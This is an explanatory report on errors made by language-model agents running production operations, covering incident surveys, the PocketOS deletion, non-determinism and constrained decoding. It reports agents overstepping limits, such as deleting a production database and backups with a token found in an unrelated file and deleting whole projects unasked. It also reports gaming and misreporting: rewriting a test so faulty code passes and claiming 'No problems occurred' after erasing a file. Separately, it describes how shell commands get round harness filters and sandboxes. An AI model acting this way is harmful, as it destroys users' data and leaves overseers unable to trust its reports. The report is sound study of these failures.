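# Reducing errors when language models run production operations

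## How a language model runs operations and what goes wrong

Operations is the work of keeping computer systems running after programmers have built them. It includes watching measurements, answering alerts, finding out why a service has slowed down, changing configurations, and fixing what breaks. Engineers call the systems that customers depend on *production*, and most teams keep a separate copy, called *staging*, for testing changes. Scripts, which follow fixed steps, have done some operations work for decades. Companies now also use large language models for some of it. These programs generate text and, with suitable software around them, can run commands on live systems.

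*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A team releases a routine update and one service starts to respond too slowly. The model looks up what changed and who owns the service, runs a few queries on the logs and measurements, and proposes a remedy, such as switching the new feature off or sending traffic elsewhere. Any change to the system then goes through automatic checks and is applied to a small part of the system first, and it can be undone if things get worse.

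The damage a mistake can do depends on the model's authority, which Bilal and colleagues describe as a ladder. On the lowest rung, the model can only read. Higher up, it can draft a change but not apply it, and at the top it applies changes continuously and checks the results itself. Their survey of 185 papers, standards and other records found comparatively strong evidence for looking things up and diagnosing faults, but much less complete evidence for configuration changes and unattended operation. This gap is concerning because a wrong deletion can destroy data, while a wrong diagnosis mostly wastes an engineer's time.

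### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, engineers run it inside an ordinary program called a *harness*, which carries out the model's requests and enforces any limits the engineers set. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop inside a harness, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task.

Suppose a monitoring system raises an alert because a disk is nearly full. The harness assembles the model's *context*, a text containing the standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the alert. The model uses this text to calculate a probability for every *token* (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and calculates again. After a few dozen repetitions, the new text may contain a *tool call*, a structured request to run a function or command with specific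 arguments. Here it might be a request to run `df -h`, which lists how full each disk is.

The harness recognises the request and checks it against its rules, then runs the command, refuses it or asks a person. It adds the command's output to the context, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a call that lists the largest directories on the full disk. The loop ends when the model writes a reply that contains no tool call, or when the harness or a person stops it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions of hundreds of such turns, in which the agent has the same privileges as the user who started it.

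Apart from its training, the model has only the text in its context window to work from during a task. That text represents a disk only as a name such as `backup-db-vol-01` and a percentage that was correct when a command printed it but may have changed since. If a long session produces more text than fits, the harness condenses the older parts and can lose an instruction in the process. The harness also runs any permitted command the model writes, because nothing in the basic loop checks the command against its purpose.

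### A valid command that destroys the backups

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, invented a scenario that shows the difficulty well. An agent has the job of keeping a database's disk use below 80%. A storage alert arrives, and the agent finds that the volume holding past backups (a volume is a unit of storage that programs treat as a disk) is 95% full. Old backups can go, so the agent looks for some. The volume contains a directory named `/backups/active/`. The people who named it meant the active restore points, the copies from which they would rebuild the production database. The agent takes "active" to mean backups that are still being compiled, and runs this command:

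```
kubectl exec -it db-client-pod -- rm -rf /backups/active/*
```

The first half of the command uses `kubectl`, which controls Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. The second half deletes everything in the directory without asking for confirmation. The command has correct syntax, matches the patterns the operators have allowed, and is within the agent's permissions, but it deletes the only usable backups. The database keeps working, so customers notice nothing, and the loss becomes permanent only if a disk fails before someone makes new copies.

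He and Yu do not explain why half-finished backups would be safe to delete, and a more careful agent might have questioned that. But any mistaken belief that the directory was disposable would have led to the same command. The usual protections do not help much. A policy engine, which compares requests with fixed rules, would allow the command because it breaks no rule. An audit log records the deletion after the files are gone. Software that keeps several servers in agreement would copy the deletion to all of them.

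### Four kinds of error

A command can have **invalid syntax**, such as a misspelt option, a missing bracket, or a word where the program expects a number. This is usually the least harmful error, because the program rejects the command and the harness passes the error message back to the model, which can try again. A slip that still forms a valid command can do more harm. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file whose name was a single tilde. The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, treats an unquoted tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead. In another case, faulty quotation marks turned a command into one that wiped an entire drive.

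A command can also rest on **wrong facts**. The model may invent a resource, which is one form of *hallucination*, output that states or assumes something false or unsupported. An invented volume name tends to produce a "not found" message and do little harm. Mistaking one resource for another is worse, because the resource exists and the command works. The backup deletion was a mistake of this kind. He and Yu list another among the typical failures of agents, confusing production with staging because their names look alike.

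**Wrong scope** means the agent works on the right problem but changes more than it should. He and Yu describe an agent asked to fix a database connection that keeps timing out. It wrongly concludes that a firewall is blocking the traffic and opens the database to every address on the internet, but the actual fault is a local routing issue. Zhong and colleagues report a real case in which a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code.

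In the remaining kind of error, the agent relies on **stale evidence** and takes an action that would have been right earlier. A production system changes while an agent works on it, often because of other people and programs. For example, an agent might see that a standby database is idle, run other queries for ten minutes, and then shut the standby down just after the main database has failed and the standby has taken over.

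Invalid syntax is the only error a reader can reliably spot from the command alone. Spotting wrong facts, wrong scope or stale evidence requires some knowledge of the system, the task or current conditions.

### What 290 public reports show

The largest set of real cases comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files they had access to, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are issues that users filed on GitHub. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61).

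The 290 cases consist of 158 in which someone suffered confirmed harm, 49 that demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 that describe a flaw without any demonstrated damage.

To label the causes, the researchers read 100 reports themselves and wrote definitions. They then had a language-model agent label all 290, compared its labels with their own on the first 100, and reviewed its output while refining the definitions. The test was a little easy because they used the same 100 reports to write the definitions and to check the agent, though their manual review of the other labels partly makes up for this.

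| Contributor | Reports, of 290 | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), an attacker's instructions followed (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), rigid policies (130) |
| User | 105 | Everything approved automatically (80), uninformative approval requests (31) |

The counts overlap at every level. Those for the three contributors add up to 491, an average of about 1.7 per report. The mix of sources raises the harness count relative to the model count, so the higher harness count is not good evidence that harnesses cause more trouble than models do. For example, if someone finds a hole in a protection and reports it to the harness's developers, that report adds to the harness count even if no model has yet made a mistake.

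Of the 130 wrong actions, Zhong and colleagues classified 76 as having a wrong goal, 50 as having the wrong scope and 27 as incorrect use of a tool, with some overlap. A wrong goal means the agent did something other than what the user wanted, such as deleting files it was supposed to archive or rewriting a test so that faulty code would pass. This category fits awkwardly into the four kinds of error above, since the agent may have the right files and do the wrong thing to them. Their scheme has no category for stale evidence, perhaps because files on one developer's machine rarely change without the agent knowing. This is a reason to be careful about applying these proportions to production.

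In 38 of the 56 cases of unfollowed instructions, the model had the instruction in its context but did not follow it. In 28, the harness had dropped the instruction from the context when it condensed a long session. A better model would not fix those 28 cases, because no model can follow an instruction that is missing from its context.

The harness failures mostly happen because rules on a harness's file tools do not apply to commands run in its shell. The harness can check every use of its own tools for reading and writing files, but it also supplies a shell because agents need to run arbitrary programs. In 77 reports an agent got around a restriction through the shell, or could have, for instance by printing a protected file with `cat`. Filters on shell commands are meant to prevent this, but they match a command's text and not its effect, so blocking `rm` does not block `find -delete`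 or a line of Python that removes the same file. Filters failed this way in 52 reports. Sandboxes, which confine a command to certain files, figure in 41 reports. They often block legitimate work such as running tests, so users switch them off, and they do not protect the files inside them.

Strict rules can also lead users to turn safeguards off. One user disabled Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Many of the 80 users who let the agent run without approvals were trying to avoid hundreds of approval requests per session, a problem usually called approval fatigue.

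Of the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% were of bad writes, 39% of deletions and 17% of leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm went beyond the project the agent was working on. Among the reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68%; one agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Among those where the extent of data recovery is known, the user could not recover everything in 40% (23% lost all the affected data and 17% lost part), recovered it with substantial effort, for example from backups, in 29%, and recovered it easily in 31%. Because of these findings, the researchers built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them.

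These reports can't be used to calculate an error rate because they don't show how many sessions or commands the agents ran. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor don't establish that Cursor is safer, since Claude Code may have more users, or users who are more likely to file bug reports. People also seldom report losing a file they recovered with a single command, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often damage is permanent. The reports omit damage that nobody noticed and, presumably, much of what companies dealt with in private. They are still good evidence that these failures happen in products people use every day, and of how they happen.

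### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

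The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It searched for an API token and found one in an unrelated file. An API token is a secret string that lets a program give orders to a service, and is unrelated to the tokens of text that a model generates. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a volume that held production data. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

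The agent used a Railway token. Crane writes that the token was for adding and removing web domains, and Abdelwahab writes that it gave access to the whole account. Both print the same command, which sends the token to Railway's own address, and the same request also deleted the backups. Press accounts disagree about the credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, then looked for the backups and deleted them too. Neither first-hand account supports this. Smith's article is built around an interview with the head of a firm that sells credential management.

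According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the company used the agent on live infrastructure instead of keeping it in a test environment. This is compatible with the founder's account, because the task was in staging but the token gave access to production.

The two sides disagree more about who was to blame for the token's broad access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned him that a token made for domains could delete volumes. The first claim is overstated, since Railway's *Public API Reference* describes tokens limited to one environment of one project, and Abdelwahab says the right scope existed at the time. But he concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the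 work needed.

Eleven days before the PocketOS case, another Railway customer had lost a volume. A Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while deletions made in the web dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API.

When Crane wrote his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, he had only a three-month-old backup, and people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. Railway's ordinary backups had been deleted with the volume, but the company also kept separate off-site copies for disasters, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered everything. Crane later confirmed the recovery, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*.

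Much of the coverage dwelt on the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. This explanation deserves less weight than it got, because a model answers such a question as it answers any other, by generating plausible text from its context, and that text need not describe what produced the earlier command. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, in The Verge, gave a similar caution about details that came from the chatbot. In addition, the rule the agent said it had broken was about commands in git, the version-control program, and did not mention storage volumes. If the explanation is nevertheless right, the deletion began with the false assumption that the volume belonged only to staging, and the token allowed the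 agent to act on that assumption and delete a production database.

### How small errors add up

An agent that is nearly always right at each step can still often make a mistake over a whole task. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 20-step run is flawless about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), so nearly one run in five contains an error. The share of flawless runs falls to 37% over 100 steps and 13% over 200. Each step would need to succeed about 99.95% of the time for 99% of 20-step runs to be flawless.

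Errors at different steps are probably not independent. An agent that has misread the word "active" keeps the misreading in its context, so errors will tend to cluster in some runs and leave others clean. For a fixed error rate, this makes flawless runs more common. If each of 20 steps goes wrong in 1% of runs, the share of flawless runs can range from 80%, when no run contains two errors, to 99%, when all the errors fall in the same runs. The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case. However, clustering makes the runs with errors worse, because one misreading can spoil a dozen commands in a row.

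A run can still succeed if it contains an error. If the agent mistypes an option, it gets an error message and corrects itself on the next turn. Most of the steps in a disk cleanup only read data, and a mistake in one of them does no damage until a command that deletes something relies on it. Operators would like to know how often an error is still uncorrected when such a command runs. They cannot get that number from public reports, so they would have to log their own agent's runs and count.

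## Why the same request can produce different commands

Two runs of an agent on the same task often differ, even if nobody changed the request. Engineers call this *non-determinism*, meaning that the same input produces different outputs. The variation comes from the random choice of tokens, rounding in the server's arithmetic, new versions of the model, and changes in the system the agent reads. The last two don't strictly fit the definition, because the model or its input has changed, but the operator still gets a different command for the same request.

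### Random sampling

Each token's probability comes from a score that the model calculates, and the serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much the draw favours high scores. Suppose an agent has just written `kubectl` and there are three candidates for the next word: `get` and `describe`, which only read, and `delete`. With invented scores of 5, 4 and 1, the probabilities are:

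| Temperature | `get` | `describe` | `delete` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 72% | 27% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 7.8% |

At temperature 1, this agent would start a deletion about once in 76 runs, and at 0.5, about once in 3,400. But a lower temperature only helps if the highest-scoring token is the right one. If `delete` wrongly scored highest, lowering the temperature would make the deletion more likely.

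The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting serving software always takes the highest-scoring token. Above zero, the random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same series of draws.

Customers who rent a model through a company's API often have less control than this. Two related settings, `top_p` and `top_k`, exclude unlikely tokens from the draw. Anthropic marks both as deprecated in the reference for its programming library, and models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 do not support them. Claude Sonnet 5 also ignores the temperature, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A script that sets the temperature to zero will keep running without an error after an upgrade to Sonnet 5, but the setting will no longer affect the sampling.

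### Rounding at temperature zero

Temperature zero removes the random draw, so the same context should always give the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round.

A calculator that keeps three significant digits can give two different answers for 1,000 + 4 + 4, depending on the order of addition. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models work in binary and add up thousands of numbers at a time, but their results depend on the order in the same way.

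The usual explanation for changes of order was that a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. In September 2025 Horace He showed in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that this is mostly wrong. He ran the same matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times and got the same result every time, down to the last bit. The order changes because of how busy the server is:

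1. The server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a *batch* and processes them together. A busy server has larger batches.
2. The software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core of the GPU can take a whole sum. In a small one some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results.
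3. The different grouping rounds differently, so the scores of the tokens shift very slightly.
4. If two tokens were almost tied for first place, they can change places, and the model writes a different token.

A user's output therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

To measure the effect, Horace He asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

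The 80 answers don't necessarily differ in substance. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often the substance changes. It tested two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text of 790 solutions but the final answer of only 33 (2.5%). For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the text of 484 solutions and the final answer of 16. An agent would presumably be affected more often over a whole task, because it makes many choices in a row.

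### The cost of removing the effect

A *kernel* is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But generating 1,000 short texts with a small model took 26 seconds with the ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the batch-invariant ones, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

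The developers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, soon reduced the extra time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original kernels (the 42 seconds above). But a request for repeatable output can also slow down other users' requests. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single such request forced its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why operators have largely kept deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

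By late 2026 the two best-known open-source serving programs both had a mode for repeatable outputs. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes its version as a beta feature that operators switch on with an environment variable. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a command-line flag that is off by default. SGLang's mode also uses a fixed seed unless the user supplies another, so its outputs are meant to repeat even above temperature zero. But Xin and colleagues found that seeded outputs changed whenever another request in the same batch used a different sampling method, and repeated only when every request sampled with an ordinary temperature.

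The same researchers measured the delay per token on four high-end GPUs. SGLang's repeatable mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its normal mode, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they overstate the slowdown on a well-sized server. The researchers' own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and only fixes in advance which of them to use. Its median delay was 8 to 11% above normal. These are the developers' own measurements, and the speed depends on the traffic resembling what they tuned the system for. One test took four times as long with settings tuned for another kind of traffic. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads each batch to a repeatable shape. LLM-42 generates text with the fast kernels, recalculates it in a fixed order, and discards any tokens that don't match.

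Even these methods guarantee the same output only on the same setup. Thinking Machines Lab warns that the numbers can change with the type of GPU or the software version, and Xin and colleagues say they can also change with the model or how it is divided among GPUs. The methods are also available only to people who run their own servers. Customers of a hosted API can't choose the provider's kernels, and on newer Claude models they can't choose the temperature either.

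### New model versions and changing systems

When a provider replaces a model, the probability of every output may change. OpenRouter's guide to Claude Sonnet 5 lists other differences, including a new way of controlling how long the model reasons and real-time safeguards for cybersecurity requests. An upgrade like this can affect all of an agent's runs at once, so an agent that was reliable in March might make a new mistake on every run in April. Operators can protect themselves by naming an exact version in their requests, where the provider allows it, and by repeating their tests before they switch.

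The system the agent works on changes much more often. In the networks and cloud services that Bilal and colleagues surveyed, the connections between services, the release process and the network rules now change continuously. If the agent is asked to free up disk space at 10:00 and again at 10:10, the model may receive different disk-usage percentages, file names and recent errors. Batch-invariant kernels don't prevent the resulting variation in commands, because the two contexts differ.

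Operators should not want to remove the variation caused by changes in the system, because the right command can change too, as it does when a standby database takes over from the main one. For testing, though, an engineer can remove this variation by recording what each tool returned and feeding the same results to the model again. Any remaining variation then comes from the model and its server.

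### From one token to a different set of commands

A one-token difference that would change a sentence in a chat can change a tool call in an agent, and with it everything the agent reads and does afterwards. For example, two runs might start from the same disk alert. In one, the agent first lists the largest directories, finds a runaway log file, and compresses it. In the other, it first lists the oldest files and finds the backups. Neither first command is a mistake, but in the second run a single misreading could now lead the agent to delete the backups.

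Jha, Arora and colleagues at IBM (2026) found in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* that the order of an investigation affects its conclusion. They tested agents on simulated incidents from ITBench, a set of IT problems for testing AI agents. When they changed only the order in which the agents examined the system, so that the agents worked from the symptoms to the cause, a measure of how often most runs succeeded improved by 14 to 70%. They attribute this to agents holding on to an early wrong belief even when later evidence contradicts it.

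In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined where repeated runs of the same task diverge. Six models each ran 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender, ten times per task at temperature 1. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call. When two runs diverged, they did so in the first two steps 60% of the time. This is weak evidence for watching the start of a run especially closely, because the first two steps were most of the run. Even the hard tasks took only about three tool calls on average.

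Across repeated runs of a task, the models were more consistent in which tools they chose than in the arguments they gave those tools. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. When a model chose nearly the same tools in every run, it was correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% when its choices varied more. Differences in the arguments had no clear link to correctness.

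The last result offers operators little reassurance. Rewording an email search usually still finds the same email, but changing the volume name in a delete command deletes different data. Many operations agents also do most of their work through a single shell tool, so by Yagubyan's measure, a run that lists a directory and a run that erases it would have used the same tool.

### Consistency and correctness

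If an agent always takes "active" to mean "unfinished", it will delete the backups every time. Repeatable kernels would not prevent this error, because they only help keep the agent's behavior consistent.

Suppose an agent passes 90% of single runs, and the operator repeats each task eight times. If every run of every task has an independent 10% chance of failing, the agent passes all eight repeats of a task 43% of the time (0.9⁸). If the same tasks always fail and the others always pass, it passes all eight repeats on 90% of tasks. Running each task only once would not show which case applies. Most real agents fall somewhere in between. They always pass some tasks, never pass others and sometimes pass the rest.

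If a failure is random, a second run will probably succeed, so the operator can retry or use the most common answer from several runs. Retrying works only if the operator can recognise a failed run and that run has done no damage. A programmer can often check a result by running tests, but Jha and colleagues point out that in incident management, checking a diagnosis means applying the remedy, which is risky. A lower temperature may also help if the model usually gives the right choice the highest score.

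When the same tasks always fail, retrying or voting produces the same wrong answer. Fixing these failures requires a change to the agent, such as a note explaining what the directory is for, a clearer tool description, further training or a different model. Until then, a person or a fixed rule has to catch the wrong command.

Making the output repeatable does not fix either kind of failure. A fixed seed and fixed kernels effectively replay one run, so a task that used to fail one time in ten now either always passes or always fails. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B got 93.6% of the problems right in SGLang's repeatable mode and between 93.7% and 94.0% in the normal one. Repeatability still helps with debugging, because an engineer can reproduce a failure and check whether a change fixed it.

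### Repeated runs in operations

Several studies have run the same agent on the same tasks more than once. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that 22.5% of model-task pairs had mixed results across runs on Toolathlon, a general test of tool use. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) found fairly stable results on security incidents, although GPT-4o, now an old model, varied more on the harder ones.

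Jha and colleagues found much more variation in incident diagnosis. The best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, found the cause in at least one run for 89% of incidents, in most runs for 74%, and in every run for only 51%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 89% figure, but it would badly mislead an operator who relies on a single run.

The most recent evidence comes from *Free to Look, Free to Reason* by Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They asked two agents to name the component that caused each of 90 failures recorded in public datasets. One agent was Codex, which writes its own analysis scripts, and the other queried the data with SQL, a database language. They ran each agent three times on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the data were recordings, the system looked the same in every run.

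| Correct first answer | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| In all three runs | about half of cases | about four in five |
| In some runs | 32–36% | 7–8% |
| In no run | 14–16% | about one in ten |

The approximate entries are calculated from other figures that Bi and colleagues report. The stronger model solved only a few cases that the weaker one never solved. Most of its advantage came from consistently solving cases that the weaker one solved only in some runs. The weaker model's results also varied between runs. Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs on Luna, so a comparison based on one run could easily have given the wrong winner.

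The share of cases with mixed results, where some runs were right and others wrong, indicates how random these failures were. Luna was right in about 69% of single runs. Purely random failures would have given mixed results in about 64% of cases, roughly twice the actual share. Sol was right in 84 to 87% of runs, and random failures would have given mixed results in 34 to 40% of cases, but only 7 to 8% had them. Sol's remaining failures therefore mostly recurred on every run, so retrying would gain little. Some of them may be due to errors in the test, if a dataset names the wrong component as the cause, though the researchers screened the cases for such errors.

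The agents in this study only made diagnoses, so the study does not show how often a repeated run would issue a different command that changes the system. Even if the agents had issued such commands, three runs would be too few to find a rare but destructive command. If an agent deletes the wrong thing in 1% of runs, there is a 97% chance that three runs won't include the error, and an operator would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

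## Restricting output to valid commands and schemas

An error that occurs in 1% of runs is hard to find by testing, but an engineer can sometimes make such an error impossible. *Constrained decoding* does this by ruling out certain tokens each time the model chooses the next one, without changing the model itself.

### How constrained decoding works

An engineer first writes a *schema*, a machine-checkable description of the fields, types and values an output may contain. A schema for a tool call might require an action from a fixed list and the name of a service. Schemas usually describe JSON, a text format that puts named fields inside braces. For other languages, such as a database query language, the engineer supplies a *grammar*, a set of rules for building valid text.

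The serving software then does the following:

1. Before generation starts, it turns the schema or grammar into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads text and tracks what may come next. Nested structures, such as brackets inside brackets, need a *pushdown automaton*, which also keeps a record of what is still open.
2. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token as usual.
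3. The automaton lists the tokens that could continue a valid output.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero (engineers call this *masking*) and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It draws one of the allowed tokens, updates the automaton, and returns to step 2 until the output is complete.

If the model gives token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), the new probability of an allowed token is

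*p′*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the total probability the model gave to all the allowed tokens. For every other token, *p′*(*t*) is zero.

Suppose an agent is choosing among four actions, each a single token, and the engineer has banned deletion. The other three have a total probability of 0.50, so the software divides each of them by 0.50:

| Action | Model's probability | After banning `delete` |
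|---|---|---|
| `delete` | 0.50 | 0 |
| `restart` | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| `scale` | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| `rollback` | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Restarting is still twice as likely as scaling. The ban removes one action and does nothing to help the model choose among the others.

Tokens don't always match the units of a grammar. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of an opening parenthesis and an opening brace that form one token but belong to different parts of a program. The software therefore has to compare each token with the grammar character by character.

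### Leaving room to decline

Suppose the same agent can't tell which service is at fault. It gives a probability of 0.90 to starting a sentence that explains this, 0.06 to `restart`, 0.03 to `scale` and 0.01 to `rollback`. If the schema allows only those three actions, *Z* is 0.10 and the new probabilities are again 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The harness will most likely receive a restart command, with no sign that the model would have declined nine times out of ten without the schema.

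A schema for actions should therefore include "no action" and "escalate" (hand the problem to a person) as permitted values. Engineers who run their own servers could also record *Z*. A very low value means the model put most of its probability on output the schema forbids, which is a good reason to ask a person before running the command.

Required fields can cause the same trouble, because the model has to put something in them. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) enforced an XML format on mathematics problems. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, often filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. It got 29.5% right, while an older model, GPT-5 nano, got 86.7% with the same prompt and format. If a tool call requires a volume name, the filler would have to be a volume name.

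Restricting that field to volumes that exist prevents invented names, but it can replace a harmless "not found" message with a command that works on the wrong volume. The list therefore needs an entry for "none of these". A schema for the disk alert might look like this:

```
reason:  any text
action:  compress_logs | expand_volume | no_action | escalate
volume:  one of the existing volumes | none
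```

The reason comes before the action because a model writes from left to right. If the reason came last, the model would choose the action before writing any reasoning.

### A free shell, typed calls and tested operations

The errors a schema can prevent depend on what the agent can request. A free shell accepts any command, a typed tool call has named fields with fixed types, and a tested operation is a small program that engineers wrote and tested for one job. The differences below are inferred from how each interface works, not from measured error rates.

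| Interface | What it excludes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Free shell | Only what permissions and filters block | Any program, including unexpected ways to delete files |
| Typed tool calls | Unknown tools, missing fields, wrong types and, with a list of real names, invented resources | The wrong resource, too wide a scope, an outdated decision |
| Short list of tested operations with checked parameters | Every action that engineers have not prepared, and parameters that fail a check | A permitted operation on the wrong target or at the wrong time, unless a check catches it |

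The shell workarounds that Zhong and colleagues collected show that blocking a word doesn't prevent its effect. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how easily a model finds a substitute. The researchers told models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but blocked both words and allowed ten others, such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B still chose a word with the right meaning for 83.4% of reviews, compared with 92.6% when it could use the original labels.

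Typed calls remove many slips, but they would not have saved the backups in He and Yu's scenario. The agent could have made this call:

```
{"tool": "delete_files",
 "volume": "backup-db-vol-01",
 "path": "/backups/active/"}
```

The tool, volume and directory all exist, and every field has the right type. The agent misinterpreted "active", which the schema does not define.

Typed calls also often contain a free-text field that another program will interpret. In *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*, Cheang, Hulette and colleagues (2026) examined 416 services of Amazon Web Services. In 23% of them, at least one text parameter had to be written in a specialised language, such as a query or policy language, and they counted at least 59 such languages. A schema that describes such a field only as "text" does not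 restrict its contents. Li and colleagues built a more elaborate constraint for scripts in a video game. Their parser for a small programming language tracks which variables exist and what types they have, so that a program can only use approved functions and must pass them suitable arguments.

A tested operation could have prevented the backup deletion. Instead of `delete_files`, engineers might offer `remove_old_backups`, which takes a volume and a number of days. Ordinary code inside it would check that a newer backup can be restored and block deletion of the last good copy, even if the agent misread the directory name again. Such operations can also check the current state just before acting. For example, an operation that shuts down a standby database could first check that the standby has not become the main one, which would catch an agent relying on stale evidence.

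In both cases, the protection depends on an engineer having foreseen the problem. A short list also can't handle a fault that nobody prepared for, so the agent has to escalate. If that happens often, engineers will be tempted to add a general shell as a fallback, which the agent could then use to get around every check.

### Whether restrictions make answers worse

Requiring a format might make a model worse at finding the right answer, even when the schema allows that answer. Engineers have suspected this for years and have often blamed masking. Three papers from 2026 tested the idea, and their results contradict each other less than they seem to.

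Lee and colleagues separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers as free text or in one of four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX). For each format, they ran the same prompts with and without masking. These are the averages for six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download:

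| Condition | Correct answers | Outputs in the requested format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The request alone accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost, and masking accounted for the other 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone. Masking caused larger losses than average in some cases. For the model olmo3-7b, it nearly doubled the loss, from 3.5 to 6.7 points.

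Three newer commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) did slightly better on average when the prompt requested a format. Enforcing JSON also did them little or no harm, so the loss is not inevitable. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to tool calls, because the format in their tests only affected how the answer was presented, while the structure of a tool call is part of the correct answer.

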